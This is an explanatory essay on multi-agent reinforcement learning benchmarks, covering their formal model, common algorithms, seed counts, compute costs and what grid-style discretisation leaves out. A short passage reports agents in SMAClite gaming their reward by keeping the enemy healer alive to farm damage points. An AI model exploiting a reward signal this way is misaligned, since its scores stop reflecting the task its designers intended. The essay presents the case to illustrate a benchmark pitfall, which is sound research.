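# Grid worlds and simple tasks in multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks, and what they hide about algorithm progress

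## How multi-agent learning algorithms are trained and compared

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, each a program that chooses its own actions, learn by trial and error to act in a shared world. Its likely uses are jobs that involve many machines and no single controller, such as running fleets of warehouse robots, groups of drones or self-driving cars at a junction. To test whether a new learning algorithm is better than an old one, researchers run both on a benchmark, a published test world with scoring rules, and compare the scores. Most comparisons use a handful of these worlds, and most of the worlds are small and simple, such as discs gliding on a plane, skirmishes from a video game, or robots moving between the cells of a grid. Researchers disagree about how far a higher score in such a world reflects a better algorithm,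 and there is now a fair amount of experimental evidence on the question.

### One small task and its formal model

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine algorithms on cooperative tasks. One task, slightly simplified, has two agents and two food items on an 8 by 8 grid. Each item is too heavy for one agent, so both must stand next to it and try to lift it in the same time step. Each agent sees only the cells within two of its own and cannot communicate with the other. At every step, an agent either moves one cell in any of four directions or tries to lift. When the two lift an item, they share a reward of 0.5.

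An episode is one attempt at the task, from the scattering of the food until the agents collect the last item or reach the time limit. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and in current work the policy is nearly always a neural network. The network starts with random numbers, so at first the agents wander. The algorithm then adjusts those numbers over thousands or millions of steps so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The starting numbers, the moves agents make to explore, and the position of the food all involve chance. A single number, the seed, fixes all of this randomness for one training run, and researchers repeat the run with different seeds to see how much of a result was luck.

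The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a tuple of nine elements, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. In the foraging task, these elements are as follows.

- I is the set of agents, here two.
- S is the set of states. One state records where both agents stand and where the remaining items lie. A distribution b₀ over starting states scatters everything at random.
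- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: four moves and a lift. A joint action **a** holds one action for each agent, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 of them.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′. The rules of the grid leave nothing to chance once the food is down, so here one next state has probability 1.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward for the whole team: 0.5 when both lift the same item, otherwise 0.
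- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can have, meaning every way its 5 by 5 window can look.
- O is the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to. Here the windows show what is there, without error.
- H, the horizon, is the number of steps until the episode ends, say 50.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an item lifted after 10 steps is worth about 0.45 and one lifted after 40 steps about 0.33.

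(Amato lists both H and γ, but notes that one normally uses only one of them.)

A solution is a joint policy, one policy per agent, and the best joint policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Each agent's policy maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because an item that leaves the agent's observation window is still in the same place. A feed-forward policy uses only the current observation, so it can't take the item's earlier position into account. A recurrent policy carries information from step to step, so the agent can return to the item. Amato warns that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it, though they can do well where the problem "is not really partially observable".

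Because agents act on histories, the number of possible policies also grows very quickly with the number of steps. If each agent has two possible observations and two actions, then over three steps it can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories. That allows 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies for two agents. Over five steps, there are 2⁶² joint policies, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential time, while the version with one agent that sees everything can be solved in polynomial time. These are worst-case results. The definition doesn't require the hidden information to matter or the world to be unpredictable, so a test world can be a valid Dec-POMDP and still be easy.

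### Training together, acting alone

One way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent that sees everything and picks the joint action. This works for two foragers with five actions each, which have 25 joint actions. Ten foragers would have 5¹⁰, nearly ten million, and would need perfect communication whenever they acted. The opposite approach is to let every agent learn alone. This scales easily, but each agent's environment keeps changing because its partners are learning too.

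Most current methods take a middle course called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator that exposes the full state, so the learning algorithm can use that state and all agents' observations. After training, each agent must act using only its own observations and memory. Three algorithms recur in the comparisons, and they differ mainly in how much of the shared information they use and where they use it.

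Independent PPO (IPPO) applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, to each agent separately. PPO collects a batch of episodes, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and shifts the policy towards the better ones. It limits how far the policy can move at each update, so it can reuse the same batch several times without ruining what it has learned. The expectation comes from a second network, the value function, which estimates the reward still to come. In IPPO, each agent's value function uses only what that agent has observed.

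MAPPO, or multi-agent PPO, differs from independent PPO (IPPO) only in giving the value function information about the whole team. The value function can then account for a partner approaching from just outside an agent's observation window, and so give the agent credit for waiting beside an item. The policies stay decentralised because the value function is used only in training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes MAPPO from IPPO in this way, and notes that the difference disappears in any world where each agent already observes the full state.

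QMIX is a value-based algorithm in which each agent has a network that scores its possible actions given its own history, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. During training, a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, and the algorithm corrects that estimate against the rewards the team received. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the mixing network can depend on the full state in any way, but the team's estimate never falls when an agent's score rises, so the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. For ten foragers with five actions each, finding it takes 50 comparisons instead of about ten million. The mixing network is discarded after training.

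QMIX stores old episodes and learns from them repeatedly, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates and must collect more. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore allowed methods like PPO ten times as many steps as methods like QMIX, for example 40 million against 4 million in StarCraft. They argue this is fair because a fast simulator generates new steps quickly. A comparison of how many steps each method needs would require a different setup.

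### The test worlds

Until 2019 the field had no shared benchmark for teams of this kind. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* that most papers used one-off toy problems, some of them overly simple or tuned to the algorithm being proposed, which made real progress hard to measure. Single-agent research had moved past toy domains such as grid worlds, where agents occupy cells and move one cell at a time, once it had shared benchmarks like the Atari games. The paper introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) as a shared benchmark for teams. Researchers adopted it quickly, and Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, counted over 600 citations. Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024), in *POGEMA*, call it the most prevalent multi-agent benchmark in papers at top conferences.

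SMAC uses only the combat from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in scripted program controls the enemy. An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living unit within 9 units of length, along with the last actions of visible allies and some features of the terrain. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of 6, so it has between 7 and 70 possible actions, depending on the scenario. The first release had 22 scenarios, with teams of 2 to 27 agents. Most are named after the armies involved. In 3s5z, three Stalkers and five Zealots fight an identical team, and in 27m_vs_30m, the agents' 27 Marines face 30. Other scenarios require a specific tactic, such as corridor, where six Zealots survive 24 Zerglings only if they first retreat to a narrow passage and block it.

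SMAC scores algorithms by win rate, the share of test battles won, but agents usually train on a reward that also counts progress short of victory. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard scaling, in which agents are rewarded for damage dealt and receive another 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for victory. Agents can increase this reward without winning more battles. On the corridor map, Samvelyan and colleagues saw agents settle for the immediate reward of damaging enemies and never find the passage.

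The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) are a set of tasks for a few disc-shaped agents on a flat plane. In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks. Each agent observes the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, and pushes itself in some direction. At each step, the team is penalized for collisions and for the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker cannot move but knows which of three landmarks is the target, and it sends a signal at each step to a listener that can move but does not know the target. Their shared reward falls as the listener gets farther from the target. Positions in MPE are continuous, but Samvelyan and colleagues classify it as a "gridworld-like" environment, so the label refers to simplicity as much as to actual cells.

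The two-agent example belongs to a family of tasks called Level-Based Foraging. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can collect an item if the levels of the agents trying to load it add up to at least the item's level. By changing the levels, a researcher can let agents forage alone or require all of them to load every item together. Papoudakis and colleagues defined seven tasks with two to four agents, on grids from 8 by 8 to 15 by 15. In some tasks the agents can see the whole grid, and in others they can't. Reward comes only when agents collect an item.

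Rewards are even rarer in RWARE, a multi-robot warehouse that the same group released. Two to four robots move around a grid of shelves, and each sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. A robot can go forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf. It has to find a requested shelf, carry it to a workstation and then put it back, but it is rewarded only for the delivery. An untrained robot must complete the right series of actions by chance before it learns anything. When there are four robots, they also block each other in the narrow aisles.

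POGEMA is for multi-agent pathfinding, in which many agents must reach their goals without colliding. At each step, an agent waits or moves to a neighbouring free cell. If it tries to enter an obstacle, it stays put, and if two agents try to enter the same cell, by default neither moves there. Each agent observes three square grids, 2R + 1 cells wide for a sight radius R, which show obstacles, other agents, and the direction of its goal projected onto the edge of the view. With R = 5, the observation contains 363 zeros and ones. An agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, or the whole team shares the average. Each agent has one goal in the one-shot version and gets a new goal whenever it reaches the old one in the lifelong version. Skrynnik and colleagues built POGEMA to hold more than a thousand agents and to create new maps automatically (procedural generation). It is the only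 one of the five whose team sizes resemble those in a big warehouse.

### What a claim of progress looks like

Researchers who propose a new algorithm typically train it and some older algorithms, called baselines, on a few scenarios. They pause training at intervals to test the agents with exploration switched off. They then plot the test results against the number of training steps to get a learning curve, and use the last stretch of the curve to calculate the final score they report in a table.

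*QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to correct the tendency of algorithms like QMIX to overestimate future rewards. Its main evidence is a comparison with eight baselines on eight SMAC maps, using five seeds. QSIM has the highest final median win rate on seven of the eight maps, but some of these leads are much more meaningful than others. On MMM2, a mixed battle against a larger army, it reaches 75.6%, while plain QMIX reaches 38.3%. On 1c3s5z, QSIM's 97.5% and the best baseline's 97.3% are effectively tied, given standard deviations of 0.8 and 3.0 points.

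*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five SMAC maps, one scenario from its successor SMACv2 and three MPE tasks, again with five seeds and with QMIX and MAPPO among the baselines. The abstract reports average improvements of 10.1% on the StarCraft battles and 26.9% on the MPE tasks. The StarCraft figure is a relative improvement, since the average win rate rose 7.9 percentage points, from 78.1% for the best earlier method to 86.0%. The MPE figure is a percentage of the reward collected, so its size depends on where the designers happened to set zero on the reward scale.

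Three seeds were enough for *GRASP* (2026), which compares its method with three baselines on six StarCraft scenarios. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z it reports a win rate of 78% against 62% for MAPPO. The standard deviations are 36 and 35 points. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference comes to about 29 points, nearly twice the difference itself, so this row of the table could easily have come out the other way round. (On MMM2 the gap is larger, 97% to 72%, and the runs agree better.)

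Using so few runs is worrying because their results can differ widely. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX on MMM2 twelve times in 2019, the median win rate was 0 and the best run won 87% of its battles. They advised more than ten runs per experiment, with the median and the middle half of the results on every plot. Seven years later, five runs is normal. One likely reason is the computing time required. Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 processor hours to test nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five seeds, not counting the search for good settings.

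The choice of maps also follows difficulty labels from 2019. Li and colleagues describe their eight maps as two easy, four hard and two super-hard, and other papers sort SMAC maps the same way. The labels come from Samvelyan and colleagues, who called a map easy if their version of QMIX won more than 95% of its battles there and super-hard if it made little or no progress. The labels therefore reflect how one algorithm, with one set of settings, performed at the time.

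### Three complaints

SMAC was a response to faults in earlier test environments, and it has since drawn similar criticism. Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025) identify three faults in existing environments in *CAMAR*, a benchmark for steering many agents through continuous space. Many environments are discrete, so they cannot represent the smooth movement and physical dynamics of real robots. Some are continuous and have complex tasks but handle large numbers of agents and obstacles poorly. Others are continuous and scale, but their tasks are too simple to push agents towards advanced policies.

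The authors had a new benchmark to justify, so one would expect them to criticize the old ones. But they also criticized their own work, since the worlds they cite as discrete include POGEMA, which Panov and Skrynnik also built. The three groups are less clear-cut than they look. MPE appears in the third group, among the worlds that scale, although a page later the authors write that it cannot handle hundreds of agents efficiently. Each complaint contains a factual claim, which the following sections test against published experiments. These claims concern what agents lose when movement comes in steps, what happens to algorithms as teams grow, and what skills a simple-looking task demands.

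## Why researchers build small test worlds and keep using them

The most basic reason to build small test worlds is that learning by trial and error takes a lot of practice. An agent usually needs millions of steps before it can reliably win a StarCraft battle, and a simulator has to compute every step for each seed, map and algorithm in the comparison. A small world needs much less computation. It also makes it easier to see why an algorithm fails, and once enough people have published results on it, newcomers have a reason to use it too.

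### What a fair comparison costs

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) studied variants of QMIX in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They reported collecting 10 million steps from SMAC within 9 hours, or about 310 per second, with eight copies of the game running in parallel on one desktop machine. The figure seems to describe complete training runs, so it probably includes the time spent learning.

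Suppose a researcher tests one algorithm on 14 maps with ten seeds each, slightly fewer than Samvelyan and colleagues advised. At 9 hours each, the 140 runs take 1,260 hours, or more than seven weeks. Adding four baselines brings the total to 6,300 hours, nearly nine months. This assumes the researcher already knows good settings for every algorithm. Trying ten combinations of settings for each algorithm, with one seed per map, would double the total.

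Real experiments reach similar sizes. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares nine methods on six SMAC maps with five seeds, training each for 10 million steps. At the 2021 rate, those 270 runs would take about 100 days on one machine. Laboratories have more than one machine, and newer ones are faster, but the computing time probably helps explain why researchers stop at five seeds.

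Running more copies of the game at once shortens training, but it can make the agents worse. Hu and colleagues write the total number of steps as S = E × P × I, where E is the steps in an episode, P the parallel copies and I the rounds of learning. If S and E stay fixed, doubling P halves I, so the policy gets half as many updates. In their experiments, fewer copies gave better final results for the same number of steps, though training took longer.

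Much of the computing time goes to StarCraft itself, because SMAC runs the whole commercial game on an ordinary processor even though the agents only fight a skirmish in it. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports the speed of several worlds with agents that act at random, so the figures exclude time spent on learning. One copy of the SMAC map 2s3z produced 83 steps per second, and one copy of MPE's Simple Spread produced 83,000. At those speeds, ten million steps would take about 33 hours in 2s3z and two minutes in Simple Spread.

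### Faster simulators

JaxMARL is a library of multi-agent worlds and algorithms that run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of similar calculations at once. It can simulate thousands of copies of a world side by side. The agents learn on the same chip, so the program doesn't lose time copying data between chips. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote MPE to run on a GPU, along with Overcooked, a game in which cooks on a small grid prepare and deliver soup. They also built SMAX, a simplified imitation of SMAC that doesn't need StarCraft. The table gives steps per second when agents act at random, and its StarCraft rows compare SMAC with SMAX.

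| World | Original, one copy | GPU version, one copy | GPU version, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread (MPE) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| StarCraft 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

Nearly all the gain comes from running many copies. A single copy of Simple Spread is 15 times slower on the GPU than in the original.

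These raw speeds are a poor guide to how long an experiment takes, because a training run also has to compute the agents' decisions and update their networks. If a run spends 95% of its time on simulation and 5% on learning, an infinitely fast simulator makes it only 20 times faster. The raw speed on 2s3z rose more than 30,000-fold, but Rutherford and colleagues trained agents on SMAX at most 31 times faster than on SMAC. A single run on MPE was 14 times faster.

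The gains are much larger when a researcher trains many seeds together. Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 QMIX runs on MPE in 198 seconds, while a standard library took an hour and ten minutes to complete one. On SMAX, a single run took about 10 minutes on average with PPO methods and an hour with methods like QMIX. At 10 minutes a run, the 140 runs in the budget would take 23 hours instead of 1,260, even if they ran one after another. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the battles differ, and perhaps the run lengths do too.

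QMIX benefits less than PPO from a faster simulator because the episodes it stores fill the GPU's memory. Rutherford and colleagues therefore left the two largest SMAX battles out of their comparison of PPO with QMIX and its relatives. Faster simulators thus favour algorithms that discard their data after using it.

SMAX is also a different game from SMAC. Its units are discs without shields, and it leaves out three unit types with special abilities, including the Medivac, a flying healer, so it has no version of MMM2, the map on which QSIM nearly doubled QMIX's win rate. Some of the changes are improvements. On SMAC's 27m_vs_30m, agents acting at random collect about half of the maximum reward, because almost all of it is for damage and kills. SMAX always gives half of the reward for winning. Its scripted enemy is also better at finding opponents, and uses only what each unit can see. Rutherford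 and colleagues argue that agents could always win half their battles by copying this script, so any lower win rate is a failure to learn. This is true for equal armies but not for battles like 27m_vs_30m, where the agents are outnumbered.

Michalski (2023) was more conservative with *SMAClite*, which recreates SMAC in Python and keeps its observations, actions and rewards almost unchanged. Anyone with a Python interpreter can run it, and researchers can edit its scenarios as text files without learning StarCraft's map editor. It doesn't run on a GPU, so it is slower than SMAX. In tests with ten seeds, the algorithms ranked in roughly the same order on each map as they had in SMAC, and training in SMAClite improved agents' results in the original game.

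Even so, a small difference in the rules between SMAC and SMAClite changed what agents learned. In SMAC, agents lose reward when the enemy heals. In SMAClite they don't, so on MMM2 they learned to leave the enemy's healer alive until last and collect reward for damaging the same units repeatedly. Their reward exceeded the theoretical maximum, which a researcher who looked only at reward would have mistaken for excellent play.

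(Jumanji, another collection of worlds for GPUs, is less relevant here. Rutherford and colleagues describe it as mostly single-agent, with an emphasis on combinatorial problems.)

### How cost limits the questions

Slow simulation limits the number of tasks in an experiment as well as the number of seeds. In continual learning, agents learn a series of tasks one after another and should still be able to do the early ones at the end. The interesting problems might only appear after many tasks, but *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) reports that most papers on continual reinforcement learning use only 3 to 10, because slow simulators make longer series impractical.

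MEAL is a benchmark for continual learning in teams, built on JaxMARL's version of Overcooked. A program generates a new kitchen for each task and checks that the cooks can make and deliver soup in it. Agents practise for 100 million steps per kitchen, which takes about two minutes on one high-end GPU, so a series of 100 kitchens takes a little over three hours. At the speeds in the table, one copy of the original Overcooked would need two months just to generate those 10 billion steps.

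The longer series revealed a difference between two methods that a researcher able to run only ten tasks would have missed. To limit forgetting, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates after each task how much each number in the network mattered, then penalizes later changes to the important ones. Online EWC does the same but lets old penalties fade. Tomilin and colleagues combined each method with IPPO and scored the teams by soup delivered, where 1 is the best that one cook could do alone. After 10 tasks the two methods were practically tied, at 1.60 for EWC and 1.55 for Online EWC. After 100 tasks, Online EWC still scored 1.45, but EWC had fallen to 0.23 because its penalties had piled up until the network could hardly learn anything new.

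The kitchens in this comparison were only six or seven tiles wide, and both cooks could see everything. Here the extra computing power allowed a much longer experiment in the same kind of small world, and that world was enough to expose the problem.

### Testing one difficulty at a time

Small worlds would be useful even if computing power were unlimited, because they let a researcher isolate a single difficulty. The extreme case is a game with no map. Hu and colleagues describe one in which two agents each choose one of three actions, once. If both choose the first action, the team gets 12. If only one does, the team loses 12. If neither does, the team gets 0.

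The best joint choice is obvious, but QMIX can miss it. If the partner chooses the first action, an agent should do the same, since 12 is better than −12. If the partner chooses anything else, the agent should avoid the first action, since 0 is better than −12. So the best action for an agent depends on what its partner does. QMIX can't represent this, because its team estimate must never fall when one agent's score rises, which forces each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever the partner chooses. So it may learn actions that earn 0. In a StarCraft battle, a researcher would struggle to tell this failure from poor exploration or a badly chosen setting. But this small game can't show whether the weakness ever makes QMIX lose a battle.

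MEAL gives researchers the same kind of control in a somewhat richer world. In the smallest kitchens, the score with Online EWC rose from 1.03 with one cook to 1.61 with two, and fell to 0.96 with five. Tomilin and colleagues also hid everything outside a small window around each cook. Scores fell, but most of the loss disappeared when they gave the agents a convolutional network, which is designed to pick out spatial patterns. In fully visible kitchens, the same change had made two of three methods worse. Because the kitchens stayed the same, the restricted view probably explains the difference.

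Easy tasks are also useful for testing robustness. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework* measures how well teams cope when an attacker hides parts of their observations or alters their actions, or when a teammate is missing from the start. Several of its maps are simple, such as 3m, where three Marines fight three others. Simple maps make sense here because it is hard to measure an attack's effect on a team that was already losing.

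Grids also come from pathfinding research, which traditionally represents a map as a graph, a set of places joined by edges. A planning program can search such a graph for routes that don't collide, and some planners can prove that no better set of routes exists. A square grid is about the simplest graph of this kind. Researchers who want to compare a learned policy with a planner have to give both the same problem, so a pathfinding benchmark like POGEMA naturally uses cells and one-cell moves. Reinforcement learning also has its own grid tradition. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) traces it to the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, and offers new grid worlds that run at millions of steps per second on one GPU.

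### The pull of familiar maps

Researchers need to show that a new algorithm beats existing ones, which is easier on a familiar map because they can reuse code for the baselines and check their results against published ones. On a new map, they have to convince readers that the task is worth solving. Michalski drew SMAClite's learning curves in the same format as Papoudakis and colleagues so that readers could compare them directly. Similarly, Tomilin and colleagues say they built on Overcooked because other researchers already understand it.

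Reviewers probably add to the pressure to use standard benchmarks. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) write in *Revisiting Rainbow* that, in their experience, it is quite difficult to get a new method into a major machine learning conference without results on Atari games or the standard simulated robots. They are describing single-agent research, where this expectation discourages researchers from using the smallest worlds. SMAC is the multi-agent equivalent of Atari, so similar expectations there would keep researchers using its StarCraft maps.

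These worlds were still in use in 2026. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework* tests its method on SMAC, SMACv2 and Level-Based Foraging. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same three for *Escaping Local Views*, which tries to make agents' decisions easier to interpret. MAGIC used SMAC, SMACv2 and MPE, and MEAL includes Simple Spread and SMAX alongside its kitchens. Finding out how common each world is would take a survey of the literature. Even in these few examples, researchers use the word "challenging" loosely. Sun and colleagues apply it to all three of their benchmarks, while the interaction-breaking paper introduces Level-Based Foraging as the simpler one.

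### The case for small worlds

The fullest defence of small worlds comes from single-agent research. Obando-Ceron and Castro revisited Rainbow, an influential algorithm that added six improvements to an earlier method called DQN. Its inventors tested it on 57 Atari games. One run on one game takes about five days on a specialized GPU, so five runs per game take 1,425 GPU days, before any tuning. A single GPU of that type cost about $6,000, roughly 20 times the average minimum monthly wage in South America. Most of the world's laboratories couldn't contribute evidence if only experiments on this scale counted.

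Obando-Ceron and Castro tested whether small tasks would have led to the same conclusions as the original Rainbow study. They used four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five miniature Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. The slowest control problem took under two hours on an ordinary processor. As in the original study, the usefulness of each improvement varied from task to task, but combining all six was the best choice overall. In one notable difference from the original study, learning the whole distribution of possible rewards, instead of just the average, sometimes made agents worse when it was the only improvement added to DQN.

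Because each run took little compute, they could also repeat runs far more often. Ten runs per control problem gave confidence intervals too wide to support a conclusion, so they did 100, which narrows an interval by a factor of about three. Multi-agent researchers could do the same. GRASP's 16-point lead over MAPPO on 3s5z_vs_3s6z rested on three runs per method, and the results varied so much that each method would need about 40 runs to bring the standard error down to half the lead. Forty runs would take 360 hours per method at 9 hours a run, but less than 7 hours at SMAX's 10 minutes a run.

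The most persuasive result in *Revisiting Rainbow* was found in small worlds and then held up in large ones. DQN normally learns with the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives less weight to large mistakes. Plain squared error worked much better in every small world, so Obando-Ceron and Castro tried it on 60 Atari games. Squared error with a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network, beat the original combination of Huber loss and an older optimizer on the great majority of the games. With the older optimizer, the Huber loss tended to be better, which explains why DQN's inventors had chosen it. Each Atari run takes five days, so few people would have searched for this result there.

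This evidence has limits. Obando-Ceron and Castro knew that Rainbow worked before they started, and they point out that revisiting a discovery is much easier than making it. They also don't ask the field to put less emphasis on large benchmarks.

Runs that need little compute also don't guarantee correct rankings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that wrong rankings were not uncommon in small worlds even with 30 runs, six times what most multi-agent papers use. In the position paper *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) calculate that rigorous performance comparisons will often need more compute than researchers have, and argue that the field also needs another kind of experiment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues against dismissing simple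 worlds as "too easy", but expresses doubt that ranking algorithms on small simulations is useful. These arguments suggest that small worlds are good for finding out why a method works, but much less so for deciding which method is best.

A more fundamental objection is that researchers don't need to invent better algorithms to solve easy worlds. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) argues that increasingly complex environments have driven progress in reinforcement learning, along with better methods. In multi-agent research, Rutherford and colleagues credit early StarCraft combat tasks with leading to QMIX. It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the environments, because computers became faster over the same years. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) instead emphasizes understanding how techniques transfer from the benchmark where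 researchers developed them to other problems. A small world can contribute to that understanding if someone checks the result in a larger one, as Obando-Ceron and Castro did with the loss function. Faster simulators make such checks practical, but someone still has to build the harder worlds. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that JaxMARL mostly reimplements or imitates existing environments, and so doesn't yet push the limits of multi-agent learning.

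## What is lost when space, movement and time are cut into steps

Pshenitsyn and colleagues' first complaint about existing test worlds is that many are discrete. A designer can make a world discrete by restricting agents to a fixed set of positions, restricting them to a list of actions, or making each time step long enough for every agent to finish a whole move. The common benchmarks combine these choices differently, and each choice removes a different problem that real robots have.

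### Positions, actions and time

| World | Positions | Actions | What happens in one time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| POGEMA, Level-Based Foraging | Cells | Short list | Every agent finishes its move |
| RWARE | Cells, plus the direction a robot faces | Short list | Every robot finishes a move or a turn |
| SMAC | Continuous | List of 7 to 70 | The game runs on for a short, fixed time |
| MPE | Continuous | List of five, or a push of any strength | Speeds and positions change a little |
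| CAMAR | Continuous | A push of any strength | Speeds and positions change a little |

POGEMA uses discrete space, movement and time. SMAC is partly discrete, since a unit can stand anywhere on the map but can only choose from a list of moves and targets.

MPE is harder to classify because it supports both discrete and continuous actions. In the discrete version, which researchers often use, an agent pushes itself in one of four directions or doesn't push at all. Rutherford and colleagues must have used this version when they timed QMIX on MPE, because QMIX needs a list of actions. Even in this version, each push changes an agent's speed instead of moving it a fixed distance as on a grid, so the agent keeps gliding for a while after it stops pushing.

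Like any computer simulation, CAMAR advances time in steps, but its steps are much shorter than a move. Pshenitsyn and colleagues explain that if agents decide every 0.1 units of time, the simulator has to compute 20 smaller steps between decisions to keep the motion stable. All five kinds of world still share one simplification, that every agent decides at the same instant.

### Two robots at a crossing

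Grid worlds leave out several problems of movement that a real robot has to solve. An agent stops instantly, and in POGEMA it can also change direction without turning. When POGEMA agents choose the same cell, they all stay where they are. Skrynnik and colleagues also offer a version in which one of them gets the cell. Agents that collide lose only time, although the benchmark's coordination score counts their failed moves.

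Suppose one robot is heading east and another north, and their paths cross. On the grid, each robot is in a cell next to the crossing. If both try to enter the crossing, neither moves and both lose a step. If the eastbound robot waits, the northbound one enters and the eastbound one follows a step later. Giving way delays a robot by one step, and it can decide to do so at the last moment.

Now suppose that the cells are one metre wide, and that the robots travel at 2 m/s and brake at 1 m/s². A robot's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its braking rate. Here that is 4/2 = 2 metres, or two cells. A robot that starts to brake one metre before the crossing will stop at its far edge, blocking the other robot. To give way safely, it has to decide at least two cells before the crossing.

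A full stop also delays a robot by more than one step. At 2 m/s, the robot crosses a cell in half a second, which is the length of one grid step. Braking takes 2 seconds and getting back to full speed takes another 2. The robot covers 4 metres in those 4 seconds, a distance that takes 2 seconds at full speed. It therefore loses 2 seconds, or four grid steps, even if it sets off again immediately.

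The robot can do better if it plans ahead. If it starts to slow down 3 metres before the crossing, drops to 1 m/s and then speeds up again, it arrives at full speed and only half a second late. This is the same delay as on the grid, but the robot has to decide three cells earlier, and training on the grid gives a policy no extra reward for deciding that early.

Braking matters more for faster robots. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates robots on one-metre cells, with top speeds from 1 to 4 m/s and accelerations from 0.5 to 1 m/s². If these robots brake as hard as they accelerate, the slowest stop within a metre, so a grid describes them fairly well, but the fastest need at least 8 metres.

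### Algorithms that need a list of actions

The type of action also determines which algorithms researchers can test. QMIX has to search for the highest-scoring action both when each agent chooses its next move and when the training procedure estimates how much reward the next state could lead to. With five actions, this means comparing five numbers, but an agent that can push with any strength in any direction has infinitely many actions to compare. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) describes both searches as easy with discrete actions and infeasible with continuous ones.

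One way around this is to cut the range of each action into levels. With ten levels in each of two dimensions, an agent has 100 actions, which is manageable. But each additional motor the agent controls multiplies that number by ten. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of tasks in which several agents each control some of the joints of a simulated robot. In one, an agent controls nine joints of a humanoid, so ten levels per joint would give it a billion actions.

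A more common solution is to train a second network, called the actor, that outputs an action directly. The network that scores actions is then called the critic, and training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores more highly. MADDPG is a well-known multi-agent version, in which the critics receive the whole team's observations and actions during training. But according to *Actor-Free Continuous Control*, the actor needs its own settings and more memory, and it may settle on an action that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

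PPO doesn't have this problem, because its policy can output either a probability for each discrete action or the mean and spread of a distribution over continuous actions. Its multi-agent versions, IPPO and MAPPO, therefore work in both kinds of world.

Another option is to keep most of QMIX and search for a good action by sampling, as Peng and colleagues did with a method called COMIX. Each agent samples 64 random actions, keeps the six with the highest scores, and uses them to decide where to sample the next 64. Two rounds were enough. As in QMIX, each agent can search separately. In a continuous chasing game and in the robot tasks, COMIX performed about as well as FACMAC, the actor-critic method proposed in the same paper. So QMIX's main idea works in continuous worlds, but the algorithm needs an extra search.

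In StarCraft, FACMAC did significantly better than QMIX on four of the six maps that Peng and colleagues tested. On one map with 24 agents, it learned to win every battle, while QMIX struggled to find the best policy within 2 million steps. FACMAC therefore tied with a version of QMIX in continuous worlds but often beat the original in a discrete one. The type of action may not explain this difference, because fighting a StarCraft battle and controlling a robot's joints differ in almost every other way too.

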